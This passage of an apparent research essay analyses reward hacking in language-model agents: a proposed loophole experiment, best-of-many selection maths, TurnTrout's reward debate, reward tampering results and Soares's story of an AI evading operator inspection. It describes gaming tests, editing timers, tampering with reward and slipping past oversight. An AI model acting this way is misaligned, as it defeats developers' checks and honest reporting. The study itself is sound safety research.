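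The experiment should start from a language model that has had no RL reasoning training, because earlier RL could hide or alter the effect under study. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024 for this reason. Researchers would make three copies of the model. One gets no further training, one gets RL on coding tasks with loopholes, and one gets the same amount of RL on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a way to close them. An agent searches the training environments for exploits and the developers fix what it finds, repeating the process until it finds no more. None of the training tasks should involve counting an item twice.

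The hypothetical figures below show how the results might look if a single explanation were mostly right. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with an exploit in the familiar form, then in the invented form.

| Main explanation | No RL | RL, loopholes closed | RL, loopholes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 10 / 8 | 30 / 27 | 31 / 28 |
| Recall | 30 / 2 | 32 / 3 | 33 / 3 |
| Broad rewarded habit | 5 / 4 | 8 / 7 | 60 / 45 |

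A narrow habit, limited to the exploits from training, would raise neither figure, so researchers would also have to test the models on those exploits. Real results would probably be mixed. For example, a model that trained with open loopholes might reach 60% in the familiar form but only 10% in the invented one, which would suggest that RL had made it willing to cheat but it still needed recall to recognise the opportunity.

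Researchers could also erase the agent's record after it finds the loophole in the invented game. An agent that had worked out the loophole from its context should then have to find it again. Another test would be to leave double counting switched off in some familiar games. If the agent keeps trying the trick there instead of stopping after one attempt, it is following a habit rather than responding to its results.

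The third arm is an agent without language, which receives the invented game as numbers. Researchers could train it using PPO with double counting switched off, then freeze its weights and switch double counting on. Repeating a finished item would have earned nothing in training, so the frozen agent should rarely do it. A second version should have a memory and train on many invented games with different counting rules. If this version exploited the loophole as often as the language model, varied training and memory would be enough to produce the behavior without reading or pretraining on text.

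About 200 runs per cell would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%. But 200 runs of one trained model would be weak evidence of how RL affects models in general, because the same training can produce different models. Jose and Stastny trained four or five models per condition, and the misalignment scores of their ordinary exploiting models ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Olmo would be a practical choice because its developers have published its training data and intermediate versions, so researchers could search the pretraining text for the trick that the model seemed to invent.

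## Which kind of agent better fits the worry about edge instantiation?

Edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme one that nobody meant, concerns what an agent chooses. An agent can discover a loophole, or repeat one out of habit, without choosing its actions by score at all. The worry applies in full only if four premises hold:

1. The agent scores its options.
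2. The comparison includes new options.
3. The agent takes the option with the highest score.
4. At the extremes, the score departs from what the designer meant.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program and is scored on the speed-up a timer reports. It can rewrite the slow part, which makes the program 3 times as fast. It can store the answers to the test inputs and look them up, which makes the tests run 50 times as fast. Or it can edit the timer to report a millionth of the true time, for a score of 1,000,000. An agent that meets all four premises edits the timer. An agent that stores the answers has used a loophole, but not the highest-scoring one, either because it didn't notice that it could edit the timer or because it doesn't choose purely by score.

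| Premise | Fixed-policy agent | Decision-time planner | Language-model agent | Language model in a loop that keeps the best of many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores its options | No, or only with estimates stored in training | Yes | Sometimes, in written reasoning | Yes, outside the model |
| Includes new options | Rarely | If its model predicts their effects | Often | If at least one attempt uses them |
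| Takes the top scorer | Not in general | Yes, among the plans it searches | Not reliably | Yes, among the attempts |
| Score fails at the extremes | Depends on the task | Depends on the task, and errors in its model make things worse | Depends on the task, but the model may also consider what the user meant | Depends on the task |

### Comparing in advance or at the moment of choice

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A direct optimiser evaluates courses of action and takes the best. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from inputs to solutions, so it can produce a solution without evaluating the alternatives.

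A fixed policy is usually amortised, meaning that it relies on behaviour learned in training instead of working out the best action at test time. If the timer was read-only throughout training, a frozen policy that learned to speed up programs will keep making the kinds of edit that earned reward. It does not calculate that editing the timer would now score 1,000,000. A frozen value-based agent fits the worry better because it compares the estimated values of different actions, but its estimate for editing the timer comes from training and has little to do with the new score.

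A planner scores options and takes the top one by design. Go programs that search for the move most likely to win will give up territory when ahead, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. Giving up the margin does no harm because winning is exactly what the designers wanted, so the premise that extremes are harmful is false for Go.

The planner handles new options poorly, as when DreamerV2 never crossed the safe lava. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. The model is poor at evaluating ways of playing that differ from those in its training data, which limits how much planning can improve on the policy. Predicting whole images takes large networks and a lot of effort, so MuZero's model mainly represents what is needed to predict rewards, values and moves. If a lock never made a difference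 in training, such a model may not represent whether the lock is open.

Practical planners also rely on learned shortcuts. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the Conjecture post, describes hybrids like AlphaGo, in which a learned policy gives the planner its starting point or a learned value estimate is used to cut off branches that look unpromising. If the learned part gives the door in the maze a low score, the planner may drop that branch before reaching the goal behind the door.

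A language-model agent can list all three ways of speeding up the program, estimate their scores and pick the highest, but it won't necessarily do so, because its choice is still sampled from probabilities over text. The largest Gemma model in the button experiments often worked out which button had the highest value and then pressed another one. The agent may also reject the timer edit because the user obviously wants a faster program, in which case it isn't using the timer reading as its score.

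### The best of a hundred attempts

Developers often run a language model many times on the same problem and keep the attempt with the highest score. Suppose 1% of attempts use a loophole, the attempts are independent, and those that use a loophole always outscore honest ones. The chance that none of n attempts uses a loophole is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that the attempt they keep uses one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

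| Attempts | Chance that the best one is a loophole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The model in this example hardly ever takes the loophole, and it need not have any information that its attempts are being compared. Someone who saw only the winning attempts would think the model was determined to cheat. *Optimisation* (2026) warns against confusing behaviour guided by predictions of an outcome with behaviour that some process selected for its outcome. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one maximising stage, and here that stage is a few lines of code outside the model.

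His wiki entry *Optimization* describes an optimisation process as one that reaches otherwise improbable states by searching for plans it predicts will lead to them. The loop also reaches an improbable state, but it measures results instead of predicting them. This makes it less safe in one respect, because an attempt may do damage before the loop scores it.

The 63% figure depends on cheating scoring higher than honest work. Many coding tasks are graded pass or fail, so an honest solution can tie with a cheat. If 80% of attempts pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating, and the loop keeps one passing attempt at random, it keeps a cheat about 1.2% of the time. If 1% pass honestly, this rises to 43%, and if the task has no honest solution, it is 63%. Keeping the best of many attempts is therefore riskiest on problems the model can rarely solve honestly.

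A model that cheats on 1% of attempts on average might also be cheating on every attempt at one task in a hundred and never on the others, in which case selection would not change its rate. To use the formula, a developer would need to know how often the model cheats on repeated attempts at a single task.

Like a planner, the loop always takes the top-scoring option, but it can select only from what the language model writes, so it depends on that model for new options. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of using some extreme option, a batch of 100 attempts has about a one in 10,000 chance of including it. A planner would choose that option every time, provided its own model contained the option and its search reached it.

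### When training keeps the best attempts

Reinforcing the best attempts selects in a similar way, except that the model changes. For example, a training method could run four attempts at each problem, keep the best, and adjust the model until it uses the loophole as often as the kept attempts did. If the model starts by using the loophole in 1% of attempts, and loopholes always score highest, one round raises that rate to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The next three rounds raise it to 15%, 47% and 92%.

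Actual reinforcement learning takes much smaller steps in the same direction. Two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on cheating examples also moved in that direction.

After such training, the model nearly always uses the loophole on a single attempt, so it doesn't need a loop. It also no longer needs to compare options, because training already selected the loophole over the alternatives and made using it a habit. If a better-scoring loophole then opens, the frozen model may ignore it for the same reason that the maze policy ignores the door.

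Developers add another round of selection. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts TurnTrout's claim that a trained agent need not aim at reward, but points out that researchers do try to build systems that get a lot of it. If 5% of training runs produce a model that exploits a benchmark, and a company trains 20 versions and releases the highest scorer, the released model will exploit the benchmark about 64% of the time, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

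### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) doubts that trained agents choose the way the worry assumes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described the usual picture as an AI that considers a range of outcomes and uses a rule to identify the best one. He called this an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI.

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. It gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to recognise trash and put it away. The AI may later work out what the button does, but thinking about the button has never led to reward, so the AI has no particular motive to press it.

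TurnTrout answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning must end in the optimal policy, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. He notes that an AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

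This argument works well against the idea that reward must become the agent's goal, but it leaves much of the worry about edge instantiation unanswered. The worry applies only if the agent maximises some score, but that score need not be reward. An AI that maximised the amount of trash it put away might tip over full cans to fill them again. TurnTrout writes that training produces agents that "intelligently optimize" for things like putting trash away. The doubt he expresses about the frame in the interview is more relevant to whether an agent chooses the highest-scoring option.

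Many of the replies concern agents that plan. An agent that predicts the reward of each course of action and takes the one with the highest prediction is built to pursue reward. TurnTrout grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, but considers AIXI irrelevant in practice. He and his critics disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines search with a network that evaluates positions. The critics argue that more search corrects the network's errors, so the whole system aims at winning. TurnTrout answers that most of the program's strength comes from the network, which plays extremely well without search.

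The two sides probably disagree more about how much the program searches than about the program itself. A search that looks two moves ahead relies mostly on the network's estimate of a position, while one that reaches the end of the game uses the actual result. The amount of search therefore matters more for edge instantiation than whether someone calls the system model-based.

### Gaming the task or seeking the reward

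In December 2025, TurnTrout returned to the subject because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had proved him wrong. He distinguishes specification gaming, where an AI finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result, from reward optimisation, where it raises the reward signal as an end in itself. Writing the expected test answers into a program is specification gaming. He thinks almost all the behaviour people have observed is too.

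He did retract one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent learns about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. But a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also describes clever AIs as chasing reward, and the model may come to behave accordingly. Partly for these reasons, he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after ordinary training, and try to influence the reward signal itself. Hacker-Opus went to great lengths to get an answer key, but stealing an answer key is a way of passing the test, so this behaviour would probably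 not count as trying to influence the reward signal.

Olli Järviniemi, in a review of the 2022 essay, agrees that reward does not by definition become the goal. But he counts Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on software tests as a real example of reward-seeking, and he expects more of it. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, brought up an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer with zeros. One thought this looked like reward optimisation, while another considered it specification gaming because the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera.

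Another commenter asked why the difference between cheating on tests and overwriting the reward should matter, since a deployed system may have no reward signal to overwrite. It matters a little for edge instantiation. Both behaviours produce results the designer didn't intend, but when an agent can edit its own reward, doing so is usually the highest-scoring option. An agent that cheats on tests but leaves its reward function alone is therefore not choosing that option.

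TurnTrout cites a figure from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the opportunity to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials (about 0.02%). This is evidence against the premise that language models take whatever scores highest, although the model may not have noticed the opportunity in every trial. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts could still select such rare cases. If the attempts were independent and the edited function gave the highest score, the best of 100 attempts would involve tampering 2.4% of the time, and the best of 10,000 would involve it 91% of the time.

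### Ways round a trained prohibition

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that training an AI to avoid a kind of bad behaviour will stop working as the AI gets better at general problem-solving. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that internal mechanisms cut off any thought leading that way.

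The AI notices that very long lists of instructions cause long delays. Operators are stopping to inspect the lists, but the AI can't consider this because its training cuts off thoughts about how to avoid inspection. Instead, it treats the delays as a technical obstacle. One of its processes analyzes which instructions cause them, and stalls whenever it gets close to the subject of the operators.

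A monitoring process finds only that a useful line of work keeps stalling. It translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches the graph for a solution, a method that has worked on strategy games and network routing. The graph happens to include the operators as nodes, with numbers for how carefully each one checks the AI's work. The search returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send the long list after a dozen or so much smaller requests. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts don't react because they have never operated on graphs.

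Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's objective, and that an AI good at noticing useful facts will tend to discover this by one path or another. Developers can train away a particular thought without much loss, but if they trained away the habit of looking at a problem from another angle, the AI would no longer be good at its work. He sees two remedies. Developers could build an AI whose objectives deception would not serve, or they could make sure that it never combines its abilities in a way that leads to deception. He thinks the second would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than penalising deception does.

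Soares calls his own story fanciful. Mark Xu, a researcher at the alignment group ARC, asked why the nearest strategy that the AI's inhibitions don't block would be a translation into a graph rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also thought that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own reasoning, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who seemed to think the penalty alone might work.

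The AI in the story looks for a way past an obstacle and uses the plan its search returns. It doesn't need to rank every plan and take the most extreme one, and waiting for a quiet weekday isn't extreme. The argument therefore supports the premise that a general agent's search includes new options, and the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. It gives less support to the premise that the agent picks the highest-scoring option.

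### After one loophole closes

Suppose an administrator makes the timer read-only again. The planner recalculates and stores the test answers, for a score of 50. If the test inputs then change on every run, it rewrites the program, for a score of 3. Two patches are enough here because there are only three options. Yudkowsky expects patching to fail in a large space of options, where the best remaining option is again likely to be an extreme one.

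A fixed policy that learned to edit the timer will probably keep trying the edit after it stops working. Nothing prompts the policy to look for a substitute, but it can still produce one. Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy describes a hypothetical, very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may start throwing the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. A substitute loophole is therefore only weak evidence that an agent searched competently.

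Language-model agents often return to honest work when an exploit is blocked. When Thaman closed the loopholes in her benchmark, exploits nearly disappeared and the success rate hardly changed. This is evidence against those models turning to the nearest unblocked strategy on those tasks, but honest work was an option there, and the fix may also have removed the obvious substitute exploits. On a task with no honest solution, an agent that won't give up has only substitutes left. Arbital's article notes that people also turn to substitutes, since businesses often respond to a new law with a close variant of the old practice that just satisfies the law's wording.

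After one loophole is closed, the loop can still select another. Suppose the closed loophole appeared in 1% of attempts, and another that also beats honest work appears in 0.2%. The best of 100 attempts then has an 18% chance of being a loophole, and the best of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Filtering also becomes less effective as attempts increase. If a separate check removes nine out of ten loophole attempts from the original 1%, the chance falls from 63% to 9.5% for the best of 100, but it is 63% again for the best of 1,000. The developer would need a filter that improves as fast as the number of attempts grows. Arbital suggests letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, because a list of forbidden ones will always have gaps.

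### Restraint and incapacity

A fixed policy that leaves the timer alone isn't showing restraint, because it never estimated the value of editing it. Retraining can therefore undo its good behaviour at once. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) contrasts agents with a training cut-off, which after deployment only choose actions, with agents whose dispositions keep changing as they act. A policy that a company retrains every month on recent experience is somewhere in between. It leaves a newly writable timer alone until a run edits it by chance, and the next round of training then makes the edit more likely.

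This objection is right about what the good behaviour shows, but incapacity is still useful. The policy's developers can confirm that the weights have not changed, and as long as the weights stay the same, a clever argument or a strange message will not give the agent a new ability to compare options. The developers could also test each retrained version with the new options before release, instead of assuming that earlier results still apply.

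A language model that notices the timer and leaves it alone shows something closer to real restraint. It may extend that restraint to loopholes that nobody foresaw, which a fixed policy can't do. But the restraint can depend on the prompt, and further reinforcement learning can erode it, as the experiments on reward hacking showed. Retraining can also undo a fixed policy's good behaviour.

### More general agents

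Agents with more general abilities find more options, which clearly strengthens the premise about new options. It is less clear whether generality also makes them more inclined to choose the highest-scoring option.

One commenter on TurnTrout's later essay believes that models like o3 want to "solve the task" and will do odd, novel things that training never rewarded to satisfy their idea of a solution. The commenter expects the danger to resemble that of pure reward optimisers if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continues, but doubts that o3 would tamper directly with its reward and thinks it might not be very hard to prevent AIs from solving tasks at all costs.

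TurnTrout makes a related argument in his original essay. If an agent trains on many tasks, each skill is reinforced only on its own task, while thinking about reward may be reinforced on all of them. With 1,000 equally common tasks, a habit of asking what the grader wants could get 1,000 times as many chances for reinforcement as the skill of writing sonnets. But he adds that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and a habit of asking what the user wants would also benefit from varied training wherever the grader and the user agree.

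In an Arbital exchange about whether advanced agents will maximise anything, Paul Christiano favoured approval agents, which take the actions an overseer would rate highly, over agents that pursue an explicit goal. Yudkowsky bet that if someone spelled out how an approval agent worked, it would turn out to maximise something.

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 are both highly capable, but o3 took loopholes far more often in Thaman's tests, so capability alone does not seem to determine whether a model exploits a loophole. Training and instructions evidently make a large difference to what a model does with an option it has found. These tests counted any exploit, whether or not a higher-scoring one was available. A better test of edge instantiation would offer several loopholes with different scores, like the stored answers and the timer, and record how often an agent that knows about all of them picks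 the highest-scoring one.

Even if generality strengthens only the premise about new options, that can be enough to justify the worry once someone selects the best of several attempts. Suppose a weak model edits the timer in one in a million attempts, and a more general model does so in one in a hundred because it understands what timers are for. A user who runs each model once will see almost no difference. A user who keeps the best of 100 attempts will get an edited timer 0.01% of the time from the weak model and 63% of the time from the general one.

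For this reason, a language model in such a loop fits the worry best among the agents people commonly build. The model supplies options that its training never covered, and the loop picks the one with the highest score, whether or not it matches what people intended. A planner with an accurate model of an open-ended environment would fit even better, but such models are hard to learn. One remedy Yudkowsky lists is a powerful agent that predictably invents only ordinary solutions, with no stage that pushes towards an extreme. A language model that settles for the first adequate plan comes fairly close to that by accident, unless someone runs it many times and keeps the highest-scoring plan.
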